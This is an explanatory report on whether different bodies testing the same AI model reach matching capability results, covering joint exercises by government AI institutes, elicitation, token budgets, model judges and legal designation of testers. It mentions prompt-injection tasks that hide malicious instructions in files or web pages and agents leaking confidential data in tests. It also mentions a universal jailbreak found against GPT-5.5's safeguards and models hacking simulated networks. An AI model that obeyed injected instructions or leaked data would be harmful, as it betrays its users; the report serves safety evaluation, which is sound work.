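# Whether different bodies testing the same AI model get the same result, and whether laboratory accreditation could give their findings legal authority

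## Who tests AI models, and what agreement between them would mean

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network without human help or guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Government institutes, outside evaluators and the companies that build the models all run these tests, often on the same model before its release, and each draws its own conclusions. At first those conclusions mattered mainly to developers deciding whether to release a product, but legislators have begun to write outside assessment into law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and a California law of September 2026 that allows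 the state to designate outside assessors.

When a legal duty depends on a test, it matters whether a different laboratory would have reported the same result. Fields such as medical testing already deal with this problem, partly through accreditation, in which an authoritative body checks that a laboratory is competent to carry out specified tests, and partly by having many laboratories test the same item and compare results. How far these methods could work for AI depends on who does the testing and what agreement between testers would mean.

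### The testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is one of the largest government institutes that test advanced AI. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI describes its job as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most capable models are, and reports testing them both before and after release. It relies on developers for early access, which can be inadequate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's account of its own checks.

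The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It published most of its work as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The mandate also includes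 guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation, an unusual task for a testing laboratory.

CAISSI's reporting line is changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISSI officials would come under two White House officials, the science adviser and the national cyber director. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

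Contracted evaluators are outside organisations that test a model by agreement with its developer, whether or not they are paid. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents (models that act over many steps with the help of tools), takes no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the published text. Commercial firms can also fill this role. Kalkar and colleagues recount that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with employee-like privileges, and that Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy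 Accenture to build an evaluation practice.

Developers also test their own models, usually first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes a typical process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then the measures meant to contain them, and outsiders confirm or supplement this work where appropriate. No outside body has as much access to a model as its developer. A developer's testers answer to the company, and Kalkar and colleagues think the company also largely controls what outside tests assess, who runs them, who pays for them and what the public can read about them.

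The testing bodies are less separate than this division suggests. AISI is one of METR's donors and partners, and METR has a small technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. When METR and AISI agree about a model, their agreement is still evidence, but somewhat weaker than agreement between two unconnected bodies.

### What a capability test consists of

Suppose a body wants to test whether a model can break into a protected computer. It starts with a checkpoint, a fixed, saved version of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training). It places the checkpoint inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. It also needs a set of tasks. AISI extensively uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a string of text hidden on a target machine. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output,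 and the cycle repeats until the model finds the flag or exhausts its budget. The budget may limit attempts, hours, money or tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

A grader then decides whether the model succeeded. When the task is to find a hidden flag, a program compares the model's answer with the correct string. For open-ended questions, such as those about a laboratory procedure, AISI has used another language model to mark the answers against a rubric written by experts, and has calibrated those marks against human ones. The score summarises the results, most simply as the share of tasks solved.

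Test results also depend on elicitation, which means prompting a model and giving it tools and resources so that the test shows the best it can do. A testing body can rewrite the prompts, adjust settings such as the randomness of the output, train the model further, bypass its safeguards or build a better scaffold. Too little elicitation produces a score that understates the model's capability. A body that tunes its prompts on the same tasks it later scores will overstate the capability, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

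Testing effort varies widely. AISI's early scheme had a light, automated tier that took a few days and gave low confidence, a standard tier of one to two weeks, and an elevated tier of several weeks with full expert probing. A press release could describe any of these as testing the model. A score depends on the checkpoint, scaffold, tasks, budget and grader, so two scores for "the same model" may measure rather different things. Developers update models often, and a difference in checkpoint alone can make two scores incomparable. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should cover only the version assessed, under the recorded conditions, and that an update should trigger a new review.

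### Three senses of agreement

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one body repeats the same test on the same item under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different bodies apply the same method to the same item. Poor repeatability limits how much reproducibility one can expect. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. If a body's own scores vary by ten points between runs, nobody should expect its score to fall within two points of another body's.

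People who write about AI testing use "reproducibility", "repeatable" and "replicate" loosely. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises discussions among government institutes, uses all three within a few lines without distinguishing them. These words can mean at least three different achievements.

One body can check another's result by rerunning the same scaffold, tasks, grader and settings on the same checkpoint. If the results match, the original body reported its work accurately and its software runs as described. The design may still be flawed, because a grader that marks good answers wrong will do so in both runs. Rerunning also requires the first body to hand everything over, and in the most sensitive areas it may refuse. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper by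 the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which argues for maximum transparency but accepts that evaluators should withhold some datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Those are among the capabilities that regulators worry about most.

When bodies apply the same method independently, each works from a written description and builds its own test. Comparing their results tests reproducibility in the metrologist's sense, and shows whether the description is complete enough that the result doesn't depend on who follows it. The tests are less independent if they share software. AISI publishes an evaluation framework called Inspect, and two bodies that build on it may share the same default settings and bugs.

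Testing bodies can reach the same conclusion by different methods. One might run automated tests, another might have experts probe the model by hand, and a third might compare how well novices do with and without its help. If all of them conclude that the model gives real assistance, the conclusion is much harder to dismiss, because such different methods are unlikely to share the same weaknesses. AISI has cautioned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. When the bodies disagree, however, the cause is hard to identify because their methods differ in so many ways.

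If every body adopted one standard method, their scores would probably move closer together, but they would lose the check that comes from approaching a question in different ways. In an early paper, AISI saw great value in having many parties work on the problem from several angles.

Two bodies can get the same score when testing a model and still reach opposite conclusions about its capability. Suppose Institute A and Evaluator B each give the same model 100 attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, and each sees 20 successes. Institute A reports that the model cannot reliably break in, because it fails four times in five. Evaluator B reports that the model can break in, because an attacker would try again after a failure. If every attempt is independent and has a 20% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

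Suppose a third body, Developer C, allows a smaller token budget and sees only 5 successes in 100 runs. It assumes a patient attacker who tries fifty times, which gives about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Developer C therefore agrees with Evaluator B that the model can break in, even though its measured success rate is a quarter of Evaluator B's. The three bodies differ over what "can" means, and more runs would not settle that, because all three have done the arithmetic correctly.

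METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size, the framing and granularity of its questions, and METR's own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. A second survey with the same results would not have answered this objection, because METR objected to what Anthropic inferred from the results.

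Testing bodies can also agree on a wrong result. If three bodies all give a model too few tokens, they will agree on a score that is too low. The entry on *interlaboratory comparison* from IUPAC, the international union that standardises chemical terms, covers the case in which one participating laboratory supplies the assigned value, the figure taken as correct. This kind of comparison can establish whether the participants' results are equivalent, but it does not by itself link them to a recognised measurement reference. For AI, AISI described how far tests can draw out a model's full capabilities as an open scientific question.

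### Accreditation, certification and designation

Accreditation and designation apply to the tester and certification to the thing tested, though people often use the three terms interchangeably. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to carry out specified tests; the main international standard for it is ISO/IEC 17025. Certification is a statement that a product, person or management system meets stated requirements. Designation is a legal act by which a public authority allows an organisation to perform assessments under a given law.

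For electric kettles, for example, an accreditation body confirms that a laboratory can competently measure whether kettles leak current. A certification body uses the laboratory's measurements to certify a particular model. A ministry designates the organisations whose assessments count under the product safety law. The accredited laboratory may well find that a kettle is dangerous, but that finding doesn't affect the validity of its accreditation.

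AISI wrote in an early paper that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a particular AI system, meaning to give confident assurance that it is safe. Accrediting the laboratory that ran the tests would be a smaller claim, and AISI's statement leaves that possibility open. California's law already offers designation to organisations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", as quoted by Kalkar and colleagues. A designated organisation is known as an independent verification organisation (IVO). Two organisations could meet all of these conditions and still report opposite findings on the same checkpoint.

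Such disagreement would become a legal problem under a statute that required extra security for any model that can break into a company network unaided. In the example above, the developer would be exempt under Institute A's finding but not under Evaluator B's, although both findings rest on the same 20 successes. A developer that can choose its tester can in effect choose whether the security requirement applies. The legislature could end the dispute by naming one body whose finding counts, but the outcome would then depend on the choice of body rather than on the test. A developer on the losing side could fairly ask why that body was chosen over another.

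Some disagreements between testing bodies don't change whether a developer owes a legal duty. If one body scores a model at 85% and another at 95%, and the duty begins at 30%, the developer owes it either way. How closely the bodies need to agree depends on how near the model is to the legal threshold and whether they interpret that threshold in the same way. Accreditation is relevant to part of this because, according to IUPAC, accredited laboratories are expected to take part in interlaboratory comparisons, in which two or more laboratories test the same or similar items under agreed conditions. They are expected to do so only where suitable comparisons are available, so somebody has to organise them.

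### The International Network

Government institutes work to align their testing methods mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the European Union, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, at which the UK also became coordinator.

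In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which offers recommendations to third-party evaluators. According to AISI, it covers how to make evaluations comparable, both in how evaluators generate a model's outputs and in how they score them. It also covers how to choose benchmarks, how to improve elicitation step by step, and what logs to keep. Members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents. They have also tested the same models together in a series of joint exercises.

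## Joint tests by government institutes

Members of the Network have run three joint exercises since late 2024, and pairs of institutes have also tested models together outside them. The joint exercises had several government institutes work on the same models, but how much they show about whether testing bodies agree depends on who ran the tests. In large parts of the programme, one institute ran the model while the others translated tasks or marked its output.

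### The 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, on three public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, members knew that the benchmarks were probably too easy, but they cared more about learning how to test jointly than about Llama's scores. Their technical staff met every week, wrote down the settings they chose and tried out two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect.

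On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three institutes used similar set-ups. Each showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Singapore first got 89.9%, the UK 94.8 ± 0.6% and the US 96.4 ± 0.5%. The institutes then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to output parsing and token limits. In parsing, a program has to pick the final answer out of several lines of working, and if it picks the wrong number, a correct answer counts as an error. A low token limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

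Most of Singapore's shortfall was therefore unrelated to Llama's mathematical ability. The teams found the cause within weeks, which is reassuring, but they did so by looking at each other's results. A team whose score is six points low will search its code for a bug, but one whose score matches the others probably won't, even if its code has a bug too. The corrected figures can't show how closely the three teams would have agreed if none had seen the others' scores. Members discussed registering their methods in advance next time.

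On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. They measured its performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave). The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3 ± 0.4. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time tuning them to the benchmark. It got 82.7 ± 0.3.

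This is the effect of elicitation, and it moved the score by more than nine points even though nobody was trying to hide or exaggerate anything. But each institute used only its own prompt, so the prompt's effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the institutes, including any parsing errors like the one on GSM8K. Every institute would have had to run all three prompts to separate them. Only the US ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages, so there were no other results to compare.

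### Ten languages and a model as judge

The second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether two models would respond acceptably to harmful requests in ten languages. It covered safeguards rather than capabilities, but its lessons about marking also matter for capability tests, many of which produce free text that somebody has to judge. The Korea AI Safety Institute also lists a cybersecurity benchmark, Cybench, under this exercise, but the full report covers only the language tests.

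*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models with downloadable weights. A third language model, the judge, and speakers of each language at the institutes both marked the responses. The judge and the humans disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages. The disagreements most often arose when the tested model opened with a warning but then supplied the harmful information, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning.

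Japan's institute published a breakdown of 400 Japanese responses from one of the models. Its annotators found 81 of them unacceptable. The judge marked 41 of those as unacceptable and no others, which gives a rate of about 10% instead of the annotators' 20%. Repeating the test wouldn't narrow that gap, because in every disagreement the judge was the more lenient. If the annotators are right, any institute relying on this judge would report about half the true rate.

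The human marks were not a fully independent check on the judge, though. Japan's team noted that annotators could see which model had written a response and how the judge had marked it. This may have led them to agree with the judge more often than they would have otherwise. Korea's institute used four reviewers, who sometimes disagreed significantly and occasionally changed a mark on a second look. The annotator's country could also affect the mark. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt about the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test of misuse, because the Canadian copyright expired in 2016.

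Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan also ran the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones, with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up affected the results. This is close to independent repetition, but Vij and colleagues give no comparison of these scores with Singapore's, so the public can't tell how well they matched. To check repeatability, members ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, judged the runs consistent enough, and used one per language for the analysis.

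### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Singapore led one strand, on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity. The Network published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

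Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report both strands in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In the first, two models acted as agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, some were ordinary but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and some were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. The large closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller open model passed 14% to 35%. With only 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

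Two other models served as judges. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, again depending on the language. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports averages of about 23% and 28%. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts. The humans classed the request as malicious, but the judges classed it as harmless. Both judges were mostly more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin.

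These rates are well above those of the second exercise, but the tasks and models had changed too. Members had also kept the judges' marks out of the annotators' main worksheet, so annotators no longer had those marks in view. This alone could have raised the measured disagreement.

Annotators could mark a task as impossible to assess, for instance after a technical failure, and some did so more readily than others. Under the report's definitions, such a task lowers the pass rate but is excluded from the disagreement rate, so an annotator's habits can shift both figures. Canada's and France's chapters both describe Singapore's run, but Canada's gives the closed model a pass rate of 57.1% in English and France's gives 60%. The two teams may have treated the tasks marked impossible to assess differently.

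The institutes did little independent repetition in this strand. Singapore ran every main test, once for each combination of language and model. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English annotations, which repeated the marking but not the test. France ran the benchmark on a different model with a rewritten prompt for the judge. Korea came closest to repeating a test when it ran Singapore's closed model with the same two judges, five times at each of eleven temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). It found that temperature had no significant effect. However, Korea was studying temperature, and the report presents these runs separately from its main safety findings.

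### What moved the cybersecurity scores

More members ran tests in the cybersecurity strand. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and 79 much easier ones from Intercode. All three started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a fixed set of tools, then each varied different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined for the analysis.

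Most of the changes mattered less than the pilot might suggest. On Intercode, Model E solved 67.5% of tasks with the baseline prompt and 62.0% and 62.8% with two reworked prompts that asked for more structured reasoning. Model F solved 56.5% with the baseline prompt and 55.6% and 50.8% with the reworked ones. In a statistical model that estimated all the effects together, the prompt had no significant effect. Neither did removing a single tool, partly because the agents worked around the loss, for example by running Python from the command line. Doubling the token limit to 5 million improved results very little. Prompts may have mattered much more in the pilot because the US had tuned its prompt to the benchmark, whereas the variations here were generic.

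In the detailed analysis, Model E's success fell as the temperature rose, by about 39% on Intercode between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F's hardly changed. The report's list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F instead, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary, but the detailed figures support attributing it to Model E. Seah and colleagues suggest that the models differed because of other sampling settings. Model F's were set to rule out unlikely words, so raising the temperature had less effect. Two bodies that used the same temperature but different values for these other settings could still get different scores.

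Faulty test machines were a larger problem. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or a service that didn't respond, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one Intercode task, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The scores may well be too low, but one can't simply add the failures back, because the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways.

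The models were also inconsistent between attempts at the same task. Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the Intercode tasks, and Model F did so on 57%. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The three members' separate baseline scores would best show whether their results agreed, but the published results pool them. The statistical model has terms for the benchmark, task, model, tools, prompt, token limit and temperature, but not for the institute that ran the test. Adding one might not have helped much, because each institute varied different settings, so the institute's effect would have been hard to separate from the effects of those settings. The members also shared software, including an implementation of Cybench that CAISI had built.

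### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

The best evidence on agreement comes from a smaller project, reported in June 2026 by Baek, Noh and colleagues in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The Singaporean and Korean institutes tested three models acting as office agents. Each institute developed six scenarios, and both ran all twelve, ten times per model. In one scenario, the agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and send out a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that previous meeting contain a private remark about suing the other company, and the agent fails on safety if the remark reaches outsiders.

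The institutes agreed on the scenarios, the marking criteria and the main features of the scaffold, then built their testing software separately. Singapore used an in-house system with mostly simulated tools, while Korea built on Inspect and connected some tasks to live services. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety. The letters are unrelated to those used in the earlier exercises.

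| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% (10 of 60) | 15.0% (9 of 60) |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% (35 of 60) | 35.0% (21 of 60) |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% (14 of 60) | 26.7% (16 of 60) |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% (12 of 56) | 20.0% (12 of 60) |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% (20 of 55) | 31.7% (19 of 60) |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% (10 of 52) | 18.3% (11 of 60) |

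Five of the six pairs differ by less than five points, and the sixth differs by 23. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in a hundred comparisons, though finding one among six pairs is a little less surprising. Both institutes found Model B almost perfectly safe on these scenarios, so the gap comes from how often it completed the task correctly. An institute that had tested only Model B on only these scenarios would have formed a very different view of it.

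Although the paired results were close, they differed on which model was the most competent on Korea's scenarios. In Singapore's tests, Model B met the most correctness criteria (93.5%, against 86.4% for Model A), while in Korea's tests Model A did (90.2%, against 84.5% for Model B). Some of this difference may arise because Singapore left out 17 runs that hit its limit on the number of steps, and Korea left out none. If those runs were going badly, leaving them out raised Singapore's scores.

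Baek and colleagues concluded that the variation shows "the difficulty of reproducibility" with independently built systems. They deliberately kept the differences between the two systems, so they couldn't say which difference caused which gap. The two tests were also less independent than tests by rival bodies would be, because the same language model played the user and judged the results in both, and the institutes had written the criteria together. The gaps might have been wider with separate judges.

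The marking was much more reliable than in the earlier exercises, probably because the criteria were narrow and factual. For example, the judge might check whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it contained sensitive information. In a sample of runs, human reviewers agreed with the judge on 95.6% of criteria in Korea's runs and 99.3% in Singapore's. But a run counts as fully successful only if it meets every criterion, so small errors add up. In Singapore's sample, the reviewers and the judge agreed on 91.7% of whole runs.

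### One joint number for Kimi K3

In July 2026 the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, then still called CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shortly before the Network's first meeting in 2024, AISI had reported that the two institutes had agreed to make their testing interoperable and had since run several joint exercises.

UK AISI and CAISI report their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model for such work. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

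The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The institutes concluded from the single full success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Another body, like the invented Institute A, could conclude from the nine failures that it cannot.

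The assessment attributes every figure to both institutes jointly and doesn't specify which of them ran each test. The published ExploitBench score of 32% could be the average of two separate runs, which might have agreed closely (31% and 33%) or differed widely (22% and 42%). It could also be a single measurement, if one institute ran the whole test and the other reviewed the write-up. The simulated network result is ambiguous in the same way. If each institute made five attempts, one had a 20% success rate and the other had no successes, so they might have published opposite findings if they had worked separately.

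A joint assessment is less likely to contain a gross error, because staff at both institutes presumably checked the method and were willing to defend the conclusion. But it can't be used to estimate how far a third body's result might be from 32%, because measuring agreement takes at least two results and the institutes published one.

### Joint testing and independent repetition

In joint testing, institutes divide the work, share code and usually agree on a common account of the results. Independent repetition, by contrast, requires each body to run the whole test on the same checkpoint without seeing the others' results, and then to publish its own score. The pilot's members found the parsing problem by sharing logs, but that sharing also makes their final scores weak evidence of what each would have scored alone.

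Only three comparisons in this programme, on GSM8K, SQuAD2.0 and the Singapore–Korea scenarios, show separate scores for the same model side by side. None of them measured a dangerous capability such as hacking or help with biological weapons, though legal duties are most likely to depend on the results of those tests. The published hacking scores are pooled or joint.

In the third exercise, the organisers wrote that test results and model capabilities were "not the primary focus" and that they wanted to understand the problems of method. The exercises showed that skilled government teams with no stake in the outcome can get clearly different scores from the same model, and that they can sometimes find out why if they have full access to each other's code and logs. That access would be harder to get in a legal dispute, because an evaluator hired by a developer might have no duty to show its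 logs to a government institute and good commercial reasons to refuse.

The Network could learn more from tests it has already run by publishing each institute's results separately. If the UK, Australia and the AI Office each kept their baseline runs on Cybench and Intercode, those results would give the first public comparison of several government institutes' scores on a hacking test. Japan, Australia and Singapore could do the same with their Japanese and Mandarin runs from the second exercise.

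## When bodies test the same model separately, and why their results differ

Testing bodies also examine the same model without coordinating, and a court or regulator would face such results more often than those of a joint exercise. Between 17 September and 30 October 2026, at least five bodies published findings from separate tests of how well GLM-5.3 could hack, an unusual number for one model. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, so nobody needed the company's permission to test it.

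CAISI, which published first, found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and found in their own tests that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. The research group Epoch AI ranked it first among open-weight models on its index of hacking ability, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, AsiaOne reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its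 predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

CAISI, Epoch AI and Irregular used different tests, and all three put GLM-5.3 ahead of other open-weight models. This is good evidence for the ranking but little evidence of how closely the bodies agree on how capable the model is, because nobody can convert a place on an index into a number of completed attacks.

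The companies also described the model's limits differently. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them deeply or running a complete attack. Anthropic's team emphasised the complete exploits. Each company has a commercial reason to prefer its own description. A later experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* fits Anthropic's description better. In that experiment, GLM-5.3 took security fixes for Firefox that had been published but not yet shipped to users and turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

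### Budget and elicitation

In the Network's 2025 exercise, doubling the token limit hardly changed the hacking scores, but newer models make much better use of a larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an experiment in which AISI and Irregular each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the models condense their earlier work to fit within the text they could process at once. Success rates kept rising as the budget grew, and rose more for the newer models. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

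AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, two bodies that allowed 5 million and 20 million tokens would report scores about 11 points apart, even if their tests were otherwise identical.

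The effect is larger when a body reports a time horizon instead of a success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the most capable models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. No model AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, on less than 30 million tokens, so a body with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no full successes.

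Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated rate of progress is about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If two bodies keep different token limits from year to year, their results could therefore differ more with each new model. But on HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

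Cost doesn't fully explain the low limits. Runs at AISI's 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $9,600 per model. That is a modest sum for a government institute, though the total grows with every extra model and setting.

Token budgets are hard to compare because bodies count tokens differently. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the limit for capture-the-flag tasks was 1 million "weighted" tokens. The weighted total was every token the model wrote, plus 23% of the new tokens it read, plus 2% of all the tokens it read, including repeats. Repeats add up because an agent rereads its history at every turn. Suppose an agent writes 150,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and processes 36 million input tokens altogether. Its weighted total is 150,000 + 115,000 + 720,000, or 985,000,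 which is just within the limit. If AISI counts every token processed, its limit of 50 million would be fairly close to CAISI's 1 million for this agent, rather than fifty times as large.

The choice of prompt can also affect results. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt only asked the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence in a fixed format. A body that used the same standard prompt for every model would have reported the lower scores.

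Scaffolds have had larger effects. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised success on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% over a basic scaffold in late 2024, although the difference later shrank. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one version of this benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely reasons are its prompt, scaffold and token budget. Readers can allow for a consistent difference like this once they know about it, but not when a body doesn't publish its settings.

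### Different copies of the model

Two bodies can test different versions of a model under the same name. In November 2025, AISI published alignment tests of several Claude models, including a "pre-release snapshot" of Opus 4.5. If Anthropic changed the weights between that snapshot and the release, AISI's Opus 4.5 results are for a version that the public never used.

CAISI's July 2026 report gives a clearer case. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, because it wanted to measure the most these models could do. System-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are placed around a model and are separate from the refusals that developers train into it. The public versions have these safeguards on, so a body without CAISI's access would meet more refusals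 and probably report lower scores. Both results could be correct, since one measures what the model can do and the other what a customer can get from it. A law about models that "can" break into a network would need to specify which of these it covers.

The difference also distorts comparisons between models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers faces no outside filters. A body that tested only public versions would therefore underrate closed models, making open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

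Safeguards can also change during a test, as they did with GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that drew out prohibited content for every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made a fix, which AISI couldn't properly check. Citing the jailbreak as evidence about the released GPT-5.5 therefore means relying on a test of an earlier configuration.

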